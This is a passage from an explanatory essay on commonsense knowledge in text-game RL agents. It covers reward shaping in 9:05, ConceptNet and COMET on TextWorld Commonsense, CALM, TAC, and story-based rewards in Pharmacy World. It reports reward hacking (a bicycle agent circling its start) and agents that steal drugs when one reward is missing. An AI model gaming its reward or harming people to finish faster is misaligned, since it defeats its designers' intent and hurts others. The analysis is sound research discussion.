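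The theorem also concerns only which policy is best, and training may end before the agent finds that policy. An agent with a breakfast potential might eat breakfast for a while, or permanently if training ended early. With more training, it would tend to stop.

An ideal potential would remove it sooner. Klassen points out that learning becomes easy if each state's potential equals the best policy's return from that state. In the earlier kitchen example, that return is 3.65 both before and after eating, so the bonus for eating is $0.9 \times 3.65 - 3.65 \approx -0.36$. The agent would lose points as soon as it ate the Pop-Tart, so it wouldn't have to finish the game to learn that eating wasted a step.

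This kind of shaping suits a knowledge gap much better. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues had an agent collect numbered flags in order on a grid before going to the goal, and one of their potentials was based on how many flags it had collected. The shower in Cadre's original is like one of those flags, because the player can't finish without it. A potential that rose when the player undressed, washed and put on clean clothes could lead an agent to the front door sooner, without distorting the best route. Breakfast in Peng and colleagues' version is different because it is optional, and the agent can finish without it.

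### How this differs from reward hacking

*Reward hacking* usually means that an agent collects reward without doing the task its designers intended. The bicycle agent, for example, earned its bonus for making progress while circling its starting point.

The agent in *9:05* did the task with commands any player might type. It didn't exploit a fault in the scoring or collect the same points twice.

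Whether skipping breakfast counts as reward hacking depends partly on how one describes the task. If the designers had asked for an agent that gets ready and then goes to work, the ordinary agent would have earned the full reward for doing half the job, which is closer to hacking. But Peng and colleagues gave the game only the goal of going to work.

Checking whether the bicycle reached its goal reveals that something is wrong. The *9:05* agent passes the same check every time, so someone would notice the missing breakfast only by reading the transcript or counting the optional actions.

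Potential-based shaping fixes the bicycle problem because the reward for reaching the goal was sound and only the added bonus had distorted it. In *9:05*, the game's own reward, once discounted, already ranks the seven-step route first, so any method that preserves this ranking, including potential-based shaping, also preserves the shortcut.

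## Can a knowledge base tell the agent where things belong?

If a game rewards every commonsense action and an agent still skips one, the cause is missing knowledge or poor search, not the game's objective. *Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of such games, called TextWorld Commonsense (TWC). The agent is in an untidy house and earns 1 point for each object it puts where people usually keep it. The researchers gave the agent access to ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts.

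One of the easiest games takes place in a laundry room with a washing machine, a clothes drier, a shelf, a work table and a bench. A pair of dirty grey underpants lies on the work table. The player isn't told where they should go. The best play is to take them and put them in the washing machine, and the second command earns the point. The drier might be a sensible place for underpants that weren't dirty.

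Murugesan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so an agent that goes straight to the washing machine gets a return of 0.9, while one that tries the drier first and then corrects itself gets $0.9^{3}$, or about 0.73. A fully informed agent would choose the washing machine, so an agent that chooses the drier lacks knowledge. TWC can't show whether an agent would tidy up without a reward, which is the problem with the shower in Peng and colleagues' version of *9:05*.

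### Deciding where things belong

The researchers used vocabulary pages for people learning English, including a picture dictionary and a British Council site, to compile 190 household objects and a list of plausible places for each. The places were drawn from 8 kinds of room and 56 pieces of furniture and containers. Adding adjectives such as "dirty" and "wet" brought the number of objects to 872. If the researchers had taken the correct places from ConceptNet instead, an agent with access to ConceptNet could have looked them up.

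Ten annotators then checked the answers. Each judged 70 combinations of object, room and place that the game rewards, and 30 that it doesn't. They agreed with the game in 669 of the 700 judgements on rewarded combinations. They disagreed more often on the unrewarded ones, considering the place reasonable in 47 of 300 judgements, or about 16 per cent.

Murugesan and colleagues say this seldom happens, and they made the check hard by picking wrong places that resembled the right one. The rate is probably lower for wrong places chosen at random. Still, an agent can sometimes put an object where a sensible person would and earn nothing, and the missing point is not evidence that it lacks common sense.

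An easy game has one object in one room, a medium game has two or three in one room, and a hard game has six or seven in one or two rooms. In a sample hard game, the player has to carry a wet skirt from the kitchen to the clothesline in the backyard, and the whole job takes 15 commands. Two thirds of the objects appear in the training games. The rest appear only in a separate set of test games, where a knowledge base ought to matter most because the agent has had no chance to learn by trial and error where those objects go.

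### From the description to a command

ConceptNet stores facts as triples, such as (apple, AtLocation, refrigerator). In *Commonsense Knowledge from Scene Graphs for Textual Environments*, Tanaka, Kimura and Tatsubori (2022) counted 298,394 triples in ConceptNet, covering 38,556 concepts and 46 kinds of relation. The agent has to find the few that are relevant to the room it is in.

The agent first picks out the noun phrases in the description and matches each one to a ConceptNet concept whose name appears in the phrase. "A pair of dirty gray underpants" would probably match "underpants", which would lose the word "dirty" at this stage. The agent then adds the matches to a list of everything it has come across in the game.

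Next the agent retrieves links between the concepts on the list. Murugesan and colleagues tried fetching every direct link between them, and also tried adding every neighbouring concept in ConceptNet, whether or not the game had mentioned it. A narrower rule worked best. It keeps only direct links between something the agent is carrying and something it isn't, on the assumption that the second is a possible place to put the first. At the start of the laundry game the agent's hands are empty, so it retrieves nothing and must rely on the text alone when deciding to take the underpants. Once it is holding them, it fetches any links between underpants and the washing machine, drier, shelf, table or bench.

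The agent then turns this small graph into numbers. Each concept starts as a Numberbatch vector, trained on both ordinary text and ConceptNet. A graph attention network adjusts each vector using those of the concept's neighbours, so that the vector for "underpants" reflects the places linked to it. But as Tanaka and colleagues point out, the network ignores the type of each link, so a triple about where underpants belong has no more influence than one that vaguely relates them to something else.

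Meanwhile a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time, converts the description into vectors, and another keeps a running summary of all the descriptions so far. To combine the description with the graph, the agent compares every word $i$ with every concept $j$:

$$S_{ij} = w \cdot [\,h_i \,;\, z_j \,;\, h_i \circ z_j\,]$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector for the word, $z_j$ is the vector for the concept, $\circ$ multiplies them entry by entry, the semicolons join the pieces end to end, and training sets the weights $w$. The agent uses these similarities to mix information from the text into the concepts, a technique called co-attention. Although "dirty" was left out earlier, it is still in the description, so it can now alter the vector for "underpants".

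Finally, the agent scores each command on the list of admissible actions. For "insert the dirty gray underpants into the washing machine", it takes an average of the concept vectors, giving most weight to those that seem relevant to that command. It joins this average $g_i$ to the vector $a_i$ for the command and the running summary $s$, and a small network converts the result into a score:

$$\text{score}_i = W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2\,[\,s \,;\, g_i \,;\, a_i\,] + b_2) + b_1$$

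The $W$s and $b$s are more numbers set by training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The agent turns the scores into probabilities and picks the most probable command.

The agent has to learn from the points it earns that a ConceptNet link between an object and a location is a good sign for putting the object there, since no built-in rule makes it follow these links. It learns this with the same advantage actor-critic method as KG-A2C.

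Murugesan and colleagues show the learned weights from a game with a pair of climbing shoes and two caps. The agent gave weight to concepts such as "shoe", "hat" and "hat rack". This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and a high weight doesn't prove that the concept changed the agent's choice.

### How much did ConceptNet help?

Each agent trained for 100 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the number of steps (limited to 50), then the normalised score, which is the share of available points earned. "Text only" is the same kind of agent without ConceptNet. The figures for people and for optimal play come from Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues (2021), a version of the paper with the same title.

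| | Easy, seen objects | Medium, seen | Hard, seen | Easy, unseen objects | Medium, unseen | Hard, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 17.6 / 0.86 | 38.0 / 0.74 | 49.2 / 0.54 | 19.9 / 0.79 | 43.7 / 0.52 | 50.0 / 0.27 |
| KG-A2C | 17.7 / 0.85 | 37.2 / 0.72 | 49.4 / 0.46 | 18.0 / 0.87 | 43.1 / 0.54 | 50.0 / 0.22 |
| Text and ConceptNet links | 14.2 / 0.89 | 34.7 / 0.78 | 48.5 / 0.51 | 19.1 / 0.83 | 41.0 / 0.56 | 50.0 / 0.28 |
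| Text and hand-picked links | 13.7 / 0.92 | 29.3 / 0.88 | 46.4 / 0.54 | 16.9 / 0.89 | 40.0 / 0.71 | 50.0 / 0.26 |
| Text with Numberbatch vectors | 11.8 / 0.96 | 27.1 / 0.85 | 44.2 / 0.57 | 19.8 / 0.81 | 34.5 / 0.80 | 50.0 / 0.29 |
| People (steps) | 2.1 | 5.3 | 15.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 17.7 |
| Optimal play (steps) | 2.0 | 3.6 | 15.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 14.6 |

The human figures come from 16 people who played 104 games in total, choosing each command from a drop-down list. They played until everything was in its place, so they have no separate score. They were usually close to optimal and far ahead of every agent.

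ConceptNet links gave the agent no real benefit on hard games, with either seen or unseen objects. With seen objects, the text-only agent scored 0.54 and the agent with the links scored 0.51. Murugesan and colleagues write that the agent with commonsense knowledge beats the text-only agent "in all cases", but this isn't quite true of their own table.

The strongest evidence for the links comes from the easy games with seen objects, where they saved 3.4 steps. Even there, the runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.5 steps for the agent with ConceptNet. The saving is about one and a half times its standard error, so it is only suggestive. On easy games with unseen objects, KG-A2C did slightly better than the agent with ConceptNet, even though KG-A2C's graph contains only what it has come across in the game.

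The drop from seen to unseen objects is more informative. On medium games, the text-only agent fell from 0.74 to 0.52, and the agent with ConceptNet fell from 0.78 to 0.56. If facts from ConceptNet substituted for experience, the agent that had them should have lost less. Murugesan and colleagues also noticed this and call it an open challenge.

Changing the word vectors helped more than retrieving links. The ordinary text-only agent used GloVe word vectors, which come from text alone. When the researchers replaced these with Numberbatch vectors, the agent needed about 6 fewer steps on easy games with seen objects and 11 fewer on medium ones, both more than four times the standard error. Numberbatch vectors include some of ConceptNet's content, so the agent could benefit from it without looking anything up. The agent also improved on medium games with unseen objects, where its score rose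 from 0.52 to 0.80, but not on easy ones.

The researchers also tested the language model BERT by having it pick the command it rated most likely to be the next sentence after the description. They say language models without tuning have difficulty in these games because they don't capture commonsense relationships between things, but BERT scored 0.88 on medium games with seen objects, more than the trained agent with ConceptNet links. It did worse than that agent on easy games.

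Missing knowledge explains only part of the shortfall. In the laundry room, a player who knew nothing about underpants but tried each place in turn would need 5 commands on average and never more than 8. A kitchen with eight places to try would take at most 16. The agent with ConceptNet averaged 14 steps on easy games, and with seen objects it failed to place its single object within 50 steps about one time in nine. It was probably repeating placements that had already failed. Better facts would make its first guess right more often, but it would still need to learn to search methodically after a wrong one.

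### Why the right fact is hard to retrieve

ConceptNet contains most of the objects in TWC but few of the links between those objects and their correct places. According to an appendix to the 2020 version, 85.9 per cent of the things in the games match a concept exactly, but only 12.2 per cent of the pairs of object and correct place match a single triple. The retrieval rule that worked best fetches only direct links, so for most objects it can't fetch a link to the correct place.

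Following longer chains of links finds more of the answers. Two links are enough to reach the right place for 42.7 per cent of the pairs, and three links for 66.1 per cent. To get from a cap to a hat rack, for example, the agent has to go from "cap" to "head" to "hat" to "hat rack". But every concept along the way has other neighbours, most of which have nothing to do with tidying.

The dirty underpants are even harder, because the agent has to combine the facts that underpants are clothes, dirty clothes need washing, and a washing machine washes clothes. A link from underpants to a drawer would be correct, but it would lead the agent to put the dirty underpants in the wrong place.

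The hand-picked links suggest what better retrieval might achieve. Murugesan and colleagues extracted short paths between each object and its correct place and pruned the irrelevant ones, which comes close to giving the agent the answers. On medium games this raised the score from 0.78 to 0.88 with seen objects and from 0.56 to 0.71 with unseen ones. On hard games it made little difference. They warn that their selection may contain errors and omissions, so these scores aren't an upper limit. But the hard games seem to require something else, such as planning a route through two rooms with several objects to carry.

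Too many facts can also hurt an agent's performance. Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues' first paper on the subject, *Enhancing Text-based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (2020), used a kitchen with ten objects to put away and five distractors. Here they did take the correct locations from ConceptNet, so the necessary facts were certain to be there. An agent given only the links between things it had already come across did better than one given all the links between the kitchen's contents at the start. The researchers believe that the full graph "overwhelmed" the second agent and led it to explore at random.

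If so, even a small graph was enough to distract the agent. The graphs in this task had more than 20 concepts and about as many links, a tiny fraction of ConceptNet. But a graph that grows during play also records what the agent has already found, so the agent may have benefited from this extra memory as well as from having fewer distractions. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The same paper reports a negative result from cooking games. The agent that did best had a complete graph of the game's true state, including where everything was, but no ConceptNet links. A knowledge base can only help in a game whose world resembles ordinary life, and these games place ingredients at random, so knowing where people usually keep carrots doesn't help the agent find one.

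Retrieval isn't the only option. Dambekodi and colleagues used COMET, a model that generates commonsense inferences instead of looking them up.

### Photographs, past successes and rules

Later researchers kept the tidying task but looked for commonsense knowledge in other sources. They often retrained the older agents or generated new games, so scores from different papers can't be compared.

Tanaka and colleagues used Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with scene graphs, which list the things in a picture and how they relate, such as a fork in a dishwasher. Visual Genome has more than twice as many triples as ConceptNet, and far more of them describe where things are. When they compared both with the hand-picked links from TWC, Tanaka and colleagues found 58,005 similar pairs in Visual Genome and 11,550 in ConceptNet.

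The results were less impressive than those counts. On easy games with seen objects, replacing ConceptNet with Visual Genome raised the score from 0.82 to 0.90, but on medium ones it lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.58. Training with ConceptNet first and Visual Genome afterwards gave the best score on medium games with unseen objects, 0.63 compared with 0.50 for ConceptNet alone. But that agent trained for 200 episodes and the others for 100, so the extra training may explain some of the gain. On hard games with unseen objects, both agents that used photographs did worse than the one with ConceptNet. A more basic problem is that photographs record where things happen to be, such as dirty plates on tables, which may not be where they belong.

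Atzeni, Murugesan and colleagues (2021), in *Case-based Reasoning for Better Generalization in Textual Reinforcement Learning*, had the agent reuse its own past successes. Whenever it earns a reward, it stores its recent commands, each with a compressed description of the relevant part of the situation. Later it looks for stored cases that resemble the current situation and adapts the old command to the objects now present. An agent that once earned a point by putting a dirty shirt in the washing machine might do the same with underpants. If no stored case is similar enough, an ordinary trained agent chooses the command.

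The memory made unseen objects less of an obstacle. On hard games with unseen objects, it raised the score of the agent with ConceptNet from 0.19 to 0.34, and that of BiKE, a stronger neural agent, from 0.23 to 0.40. Agents' scores on hard games fell by an average of 35 per cent between seen and unseen objects without the memory, but by 6 per cent with it. Even an agent that combined the memory with random choices scored 0.31, compared with 0.19 for the trained agent with ConceptNet but no memory.

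The same experiments repeat the original comparison, and ConceptNet links again did little for unseen objects. The text-only agent scored 0.78, 0.55 and 0.20 on the three levels, and the agent with ConceptNet scored 0.78, 0.58 and 0.19. The memory may benefit from outside knowledge, because it starts from BERT's vectors for the objects. If the agent treats underpants like a shirt, that could be because BERT learned from ordinary text that they are similar.

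Atzeni and colleagues also tried their best tidying agent on 33 Jericho games, and it matched or beat all the earlier agents on 24 of them. The tidying agent and the five others in the comparison all scored zero on *9:05*, one of the 33 games.

An agent can use explicit rules to generalise from a shirt to underpants. *EXPLORER* (Basu, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that explores with a neural network and writes logical rules based on the rewards it gets. It might learn that an apple goes in the fridge, then fail to earn a point for a rotten apple and add "rotten" as an exception. To handle new objects, it generalises its rules using WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind, with "apple" under "fruit". The paper gives an example close to the laundry game. If a dirty shirt goes in the washing machine, dirty trousers should too, because both are dirty and both are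 clothes.

Deciding how far to generalise is hard because a fruit is also part of a plant, and a plant is a living thing. Basu and colleagues have the agent prefer categories that separate its successes from its failures. The agent still learned one rule, with low confidence, that structures belong in the fridge.

On hard games with unseen objects, Basu and colleagues' agent scored up to 0.83, compared with 0.30 for a text-only agent. Their agent scored 0.63 without generalisation, so the categories account for only part of the improvement. On medium games with unseen objects, the text-only agent scored higher, 0.73 to 0.64. Basu and colleagues attribute this to games where the furniture was also new. A rule about a clothesline doesn't apply well to a clothes drier, and generalising over places produced too many false matches.

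Language models now do much of what ConceptNet was meant to do. *STARLING* (2024) describes an agent that trained on 75 games generated with a language model before training on TWC, which raised its scores and reduced the number of moves it took. *AriGraph* (2024) uses a similar task in a nine-room house to test whether language-model agents can explore and remember what they have seen. That version also deducts a point for moving an object that is already in the right place, so the agent has to recognise which objects to leave alone.

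Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, trained language models directly on medium TWC games. Before training, two small Flan-T5 models, with 78 million and 780 million parameters, completed at most 45 per cent of the games. After 500,000 steps of reinforcement learning, both completed more than 90 per cent without a knowledge base. They had much more practice than the agents of 2020, though, which trained for 100 episodes of at most 50 steps each.

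So an agent can largely learn where things belong if it is rewarded for right answers and gets enough practice. But what the models learned depended partly on how the room was presented. When Aissi and colleagues gave them the same information in a different layout, for instance with the goal and the list of possible actions in another order, the models' performance dropped.

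## Can a language model fill in what the game leaves unsaid?

ConceptNet can only supply links that somebody has stored, and it lacks most of the links an agent needs to tidy a house. A language model can generate new ones. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, trained a model on facts from ConceptNet and from ATOMIC, a collection that covers everyday events and what usually comes before and after them. Given the start of a fact, such as "bathroom" and the relation "has a", COMET writes the rest. Human raters accepted up to 91.7 per cent of its top ConceptNet-style answers and 77.5 per cent of its top ATOMIC-style ones.

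An answer that is right in general can still be wrong about a particular room. Most people would agree that a bathroom has a bathtub, but the bathroom in a given game may not have one.

### Six rewards on the way to the shower

Dambekodi and colleagues tested whether COMET's guesses could help an agent in *9:05*. The game's only point comes at the end, so they added 1-point rewards for six events: entering the bedroom, entering the bathroom, taking off the watch, taking off the dirty clothes, dropping them, and entering the shower. These events can happen in only one order, and the agent can't collect a reward twice by looping. Because the agent is rewarded for washing, the experiment concerns a knowledge gap.

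The baseline was KG-A2C, which rejects any command that mentions something missing from its knowledge graph. If its text-extraction tool overlooks the shower, the agent can't type "enter shower". Dambekodi and colleagues compared it with three variants:

- COMET-A2C adds COMET's guesses about what a place has. On entering the bathroom, it might add (bathroom, has, sink) to the graph even if the description doesn't mention a sink.
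- Q\*BERT fills the graph with a language model's answers to questions about the scene.
- KG-A2C-BERT leaves the graph alone and changes the choice of command. It takes several commands that the agent already favours, adds each one to the list of commands typed so far, and uses BERT to estimate how likely the whole sequence is. It then re-ranks the commands and draws again. This is *policy shaping*, which alters the agent's choices directly without changing the reward.

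The researchers also ran all four agents on a version of the game where the bathroom's description doesn't mention the sink, toilet or shower, though all three were still there and still worked. A person describing a bathroom might also leave them out, since everyone knows what a bathroom contains.

The table shows the furthest point each agent reached, with the number of rewards collected by then.

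| Agent | Full description | Sink, toilet and shower not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| KG-A2C | Bathroom (2) | Bathroom (2) |
| KG-A2C-BERT | Dropping the clothes (5), but only sometimes | Bathroom (2) |
| COMET-A2C | Shower (6), reliably | Shower (6), after more training than Q\*BERT |
| Q\*BERT | Shower (6), reliably | Shower (6) |

With the full description, COMET-A2C and Q\*BERT reached the part of the game where the player drives to work, with no significant difference between them. KG-A2C-BERT's average was close to the baseline's. Dambekodi and colleagues don't report that any agent finished the game.

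### Are beliefs better than a push in the right direction?

Dambekodi and colleagues conclude that adding to the agent's beliefs about the world works better than biasing its exploration, whatever the source of the commonsense knowledge. In this game the difference was large, and two quite different sources of belief got the agent into the shower. But they tested only one game and one way of biasing exploration, with four runs per agent.

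The shortened description also favoured the agents with extra beliefs. BERT could only re-rank commands that KG-A2C could produce, and KG-A2C's filter blocked any command involving a shower the text hadn't mentioned. An agent without the filter could have tried "enter shower" anyway. So the experiment shows that commonsense guesses can make up for the filter, but an agent without it might gain less from them.

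Deleting the shower doesn't obviously explain why KG-A2C-BERT did worse, either. The three rewards it lost were for taking off the watch, taking off the clothes and dropping the clothes, and the deletion didn't change any of those. Perhaps the agent needed to try the shower to learn that it had to undress, as Cobbett did when he played. With so few runs, the worse result could also be due to chance.

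Q\*BERT's result has another possible explanation. Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained its question-answering model on questions about Jericho's games, using correct answers from the game engine. They held out the nine games they tested on, but not *9:05*. If Dambekodi and colleagues reused this model, it may have already learned what was in that bathroom. COMET-A2C doesn't have this problem, so its result is better evidence that general knowledge about bathrooms helped.

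A language model's answers about a game can also be inaccurate. On the nine held-out games, Q\*BERT's model got between 8 and 64 per cent of the questions exactly right, depending on the game. In *Detective*, where it got 60 per cent right, Q\*BERT averaged 246 points and KG-A2C averaged 208. In *Zork: The Undiscovered Underground*, where it got 29 per cent right, Q\*BERT scored slightly less than KG-A2C. But Q\*BERT also scored slightly less in *Pentari*, where its model's answers were most accurate, so accurate answers don't guarantee a higher score.

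### Learning which commands people try

BERT learned from ordinary prose, which contains few text-game commands. In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) trained a language model on transcripts from ClubFloyd, a group that meets to play interactive fiction together. Its members know the genre but often don't know the particular game, and they make plenty of mistakes. The full collection has 426 transcripts covering 590 games. For the main experiments, the researchers removed every transcript of a game they planned to test, including *9:05*.

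The model, called CALM, is a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. It reads the previous description, the last command and the current description, and learns to predict what the players typed next. During play it suggests 30 commands, and a DRRN chooses among them. If $Q(o,a)$ is the DRRN's value for command $a$ after observation $o$, and $A$ is the set of suggestions, the probability of choosing $a$ is

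$$\pi(a\mid o) = \frac{e^{Q(o,a)}}{\sum_{a' \in A} e^{Q(o,a')}}$$

CALM determines what is in $A$, and the DRRN learns $Q$ from the game's reward. Yao and colleagues kept CALM fixed during this training so that it wouldn't lose its general tendencies by adapting to one game.

In the living room of *Zork*, CALM's suggestions include "move rug", which uncovers the trap door. A simpler model, which counts how often pairs of words occur together, suggests "knock on door" and "lock room" instead.

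Yao and colleagues tested CALM on 28 Jericho games, training five agents for each. CALM with the DRRN earned 9.4 per cent of the available points on average, compared with 5.6 per cent for NAIL, an agent that plays by hand-written rules. Agents given Jericho's list of admissible actions did better overall. KG-A2C earned 10.8 per cent and the ordinary DRRN 13.0 per cent. CALM still beat both in eight games. In *Inhumane* it scored 25.7 points, compared with 3.0 for KG-A2C and 0.7 for the DRRN. In *Pentari* it scored nothing, while KG-A2C scored 50.7. Every agent scored zero on *9:05*.

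CALM needed both ordinary text and game transcripts. GPT-2 without the transcripts couldn't produce commands that the games understood. A model trained on the transcripts alone averaged 6.8 per cent. Using only a fifth of the transcripts lowered the score much less, to 8.1 per cent. (Yao and colleagues ran these variations only once per game.)

Good suggestions weren't enough to play well. An agent that picked at random from CALM's 30 commands averaged a score of 1.8 per cent. The trained agents also reached much higher scores than they learned to repeat. Their best scores in each game averaged 14.7 per cent, so much of the remaining difficulty was in learning from the reward.

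CALM's common sense is also specific to playing games. It learned from what experienced players type, a large share of which is "north", "take all" and "examine". A player exploring a fictional house might pick up everything in sight, which most people don't do when getting ready for work.

### Consulting COMET when the agent is unsure

*Fire Burns, Sword Cuts* (Ryu, Shareghi and colleagues, 2022) uses COMET to steer exploration instead of adding its guesses to the agent's graph. The method rewrites the last command and the current description as a statement about PersonX, and COMET infers what PersonX needs, wants or is likely to do next. From the opening of *Zork*, for example, COMET infers that PersonX needs to walk towards the house.

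Each command then gets a score that combines the agent's preference with COMET's:

$$\phi(a) = \max_{v}\big[\,0.8\,\phi_{\text{agent}}(a) + 0.7\,\phi_{\text{fit}}(a,v) + \phi_{\text{plausible}}(v)\,\big]$$

Here $v$ ranges over COMET's inferences. The three terms are average log-probabilities that measure how likely the agent is to choose the command, how well the command fits the inference, and how plausible the inference is. The method converts the scores back into probabilities and samples a command from them. In a pitch-dark room in *Zork III*, this moved "turn on lamp" ahead of "put down lamp".

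Ryu and colleagues use COMET only when the agent is more uncertain than usual. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the agent's policy, which is high when the policy spreads probability over many options. COMET influences the agent's choice when the entropy is above the median of the last 1,000 values. Otherwise, the agent follows its own policy.

The researchers added this method to KG-A2C and trained the agent on nine Jericho games, deliberately limiting training to 25,000 steps. The scores below are averaged over all of training, so they reflect how quickly the agent found points rather than how well it played at the end.

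| Game | Type | KG-A2C | KG-A2C with COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Library* | Everyday | 12.4 | 11.5 |
| *Ludicorp* | Everyday | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| *Reverb* | Everyday | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| *Balances* | Fantasy | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| *Enchanter* | Fantasy | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| *Spirit* | Fantasy | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| *Zork I* | Fantasy | 24.7 | 30.7 |
| *Zork III* | Fantasy | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| *Zork: The Undiscovered Underground* | Fantasy | 5.0 | 6.9 |

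Scores rose in four games, but by only a fraction of a point in *Spirit* and *Zork III*. They did not rise in any of the three everyday games, where one would expect everyday knowledge to help most. Ryu and colleagues suspect this is because they tuned the method's settings on *Zork I*, which would also make the gain in *Zork I* less impressive.

The commands became more natural in all nine games, as measured by how well GPT-2 could predict them. This is weak evidence of common sense, because the method favours commands that one language model gives a high probability, and another language model would be expected to do the same.

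In *Zork I*, the agent's score collapsed when COMET intervened at every step or when COMET's output had too much weight. Common sense wouldn't suggest some of the commands that earn points in *Zork*, so an agent that always follows COMET will miss them.

### Does the agent need a language model at all?

In *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games*, Ryu, Fang and colleagues (2023) got better results without a language model or a knowledge graph. Their agent, TAC, has fewer than 2 million parameters. During training, it picks a random command from Jericho's list of admissible actions 30 per cent of the time and otherwise follows its own policy. It also gets direct feedback on which templates and objects appear in the list. In testing, it composes its own commands without the list.

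On ten popular Jericho games, TAC averaged 33 per cent of the available points, compared with 28 per cent for Q\*BERT, 25 per cent for KG-A2C and 15 per cent for CALM with the DRRN. On 29 games it averaged 15.6 per cent, compared with 10.9 for KG-A2C and 9.4 for CALM. It scored 46.3 points in *Zork I*, where the best earlier agent in the comparison scored 35. It scored zero on *9:05*, as did the five other agents in the larger comparison.

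TAC's lead over Q\*BERT is less reliable than it looks from the averages. Almost all of it comes from two games, *Zork III* and *Zork: The Undiscovered Underground*, and TAC's results in both varied widely between runs. In *The Undiscovered Underground*, it averaged 33 points with a standard deviation of 26. TAC's lead over CALM is larger and covers more games.

Ryu and colleagues argue that language models and knowledge graphs can limit exploration by leaving out useful commands. In one kitchen scene in *Zork*, Jericho listed 17 admissible actions, and CALM's 30 suggestions missed 10 of them, so the DRRN could never learn to use those actions. KG-A2C's graph didn't include the sack or the painting, so it couldn't use either.

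But TAC depends heavily on the list. Without the random admissible actions, it scored nothing in *Zork I*, *Zork III* or *Reverb*. The list gives TAC the actions that work in its current situation, while CALM had to guess them from the text. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that TAC wouldn't suit environments without such a list, and that compiling one by trying thousands of actions on a real robot could be disastrous. They say a language model might have to supply the candidates in those cases.

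The comparison therefore shows that an agent can do without a language model's suggestions when the simulator provides better ones. It is weaker evidence about COMET, because it included neither COMET-A2C nor the 2022 method. It measures only the score, so it can't show which agent behaved more like a person.

### Why a better start need not last

Q\*BERT reliably reached the shower when Dambekodi and colleagues rewarded it for doing so. Peng and colleagues used the same design for their ordinary agent, which usually skipped the shower. The two experiments used different versions of *9:05*, so they aren't a controlled comparison, but the results are what one would expect if beliefs help only with actions that earn reward.

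A push towards sensible commands at the start of training has a similar limitation. Suppose a language model gives an agent the habit of eating breakfast. In the earlier kitchen example, eating the Pop-Tart lowers the return by about 0.36. If the agent eats with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves, the average push against eating in each update is proportional to

$$p(1-p) \times 0.36$$

This is positive whenever the agent does both some of the time, so training steadily weakens the habit, at a speed that depends on how strong the habit is. The push is 0.09 when $p$ is 0.5, but only 0.0036 when $p$ is 0.99, because an agent that nearly always eats rarely finds out what happens if it doesn't. A strong habit could survive a short training run, even though the reward favours leaving.

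CALM stays fixed while the DRRN trains, so training can't remove its suggestions. But the DRRN still chooses among them by expected return. If both "eat pop-tart" and "west" are on the list, it will learn to value "west" more highly. Leaving "west" off the list would keep the player in the kitchen, but the player then couldn't go to work after breakfast.

The 2022 method keeps consulting a fixed COMET throughout training while the agent's own preference changes. Suppose COMET's inferences add 1.4 to the score for eating compared with leaving. The agent's log-probabilities have a weight of 0.8, so that advantage disappears once the agent gives leaving about six times the probability of eating, and further training can raise that ratio well beyond six. If the agent becomes confident about leaving, the method may also stop consulting COMET in the kitchen.

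Any of these methods could avoid this failure in a particular experiment. A designer could give COMET so much weight that the agent always eats, or stop training early. But the researchers judged the methods by how many points they helped the agent find, and eating breakfast earns no points in Peng and colleagues' version.

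## Can a story make the agent follow an ordinary routine?

If an agent stops taking an everyday action because it earns no reward, the obvious remedy is to reward that action. Deciding which actions to reward is harder, because an ordinary morning contains more small actions than anyone would want to list. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, researchers at Georgia Tech, proposed taking these actions from stories, since people already use stories to teach children how to behave.

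Georgia Tech's press release *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) describes a robot that has to pick up someone's prescription as quickly as possible. The robot could wait in line and pay, but robbing the pharmacy would be faster, and a robot trained only for speed would learn to do that. This shortcut hurts someone, unlike the skipped shower in *9:05*, but both are objective gaps. Knowing more about pharmacies wouldn't make the line move faster.

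### The medicine errand as an experiment

In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl simulated the errand in Pharmacy World, a small map with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring home either strong drugs, which require money and a prescription, or weak drugs, which require only money. It can generally get an item by dealing with the people there or by stealing it.

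The researchers' system, Quixote, merges a collection of stories about the errand into a tree. Each path through the tree is one acceptable way to do the errand. When an action takes the agent to the next event on a path, the agent earns 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that contain that event, so an event found in half the stories is worth 5 points. The agent loses 1 point for any other step. Quixote also tracks the agent's progress through the tree, so the agent can't keep earning points by walking in and out of the bank.

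Harrison and colleagues wrote 213 stories and matched their events to the agent's actions by hand. After 200,000 practice episodes, the agent got a prescription at the clinic, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drugs and went home. Medical examinations in Pharmacy World fail a quarter of the time. If the clinic's examination failed, the agent went to the bank and then tried the doctor's office. It bought the weak drugs if both examinations failed, and it never stole anything.

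But this good behaviour depended on a few of the rewards. Harrison and colleagues deleted one event at a time from the tree, to imitate a story event that nobody could match to an action, and trained the agent again. It still behaved acceptably in most cases, but it stole when the deleted event was withdrawing money, buying the strong drugs or buying the weak drugs. Buying takes one more step than stealing because a customer has to ask for the item first. Without a reward for buying, that extra step lost the agent a point and earned nothing.

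Something similar happened when a program matched events to actions by comparing their wording. It matched the event of buying the strong drugs to both "purchase strong drugs" and "pick up strong drugs", although picking them up without asking is theft. The agent stole the drugs unless the reward for purchasing them was large enough to outweigh the extra step.

Two hundred stories about honest customers did not make the agent generally reluctant to steal. It bought the drugs because buying earned more reward. Vice's *AI can learn values from reading* quotes Riedl and Harrison's warning that an agent trained on stories might still show "psychotic-appearing behavior" in extreme circumstances, but in Pharmacy World the agent stole when just one reward was missing.

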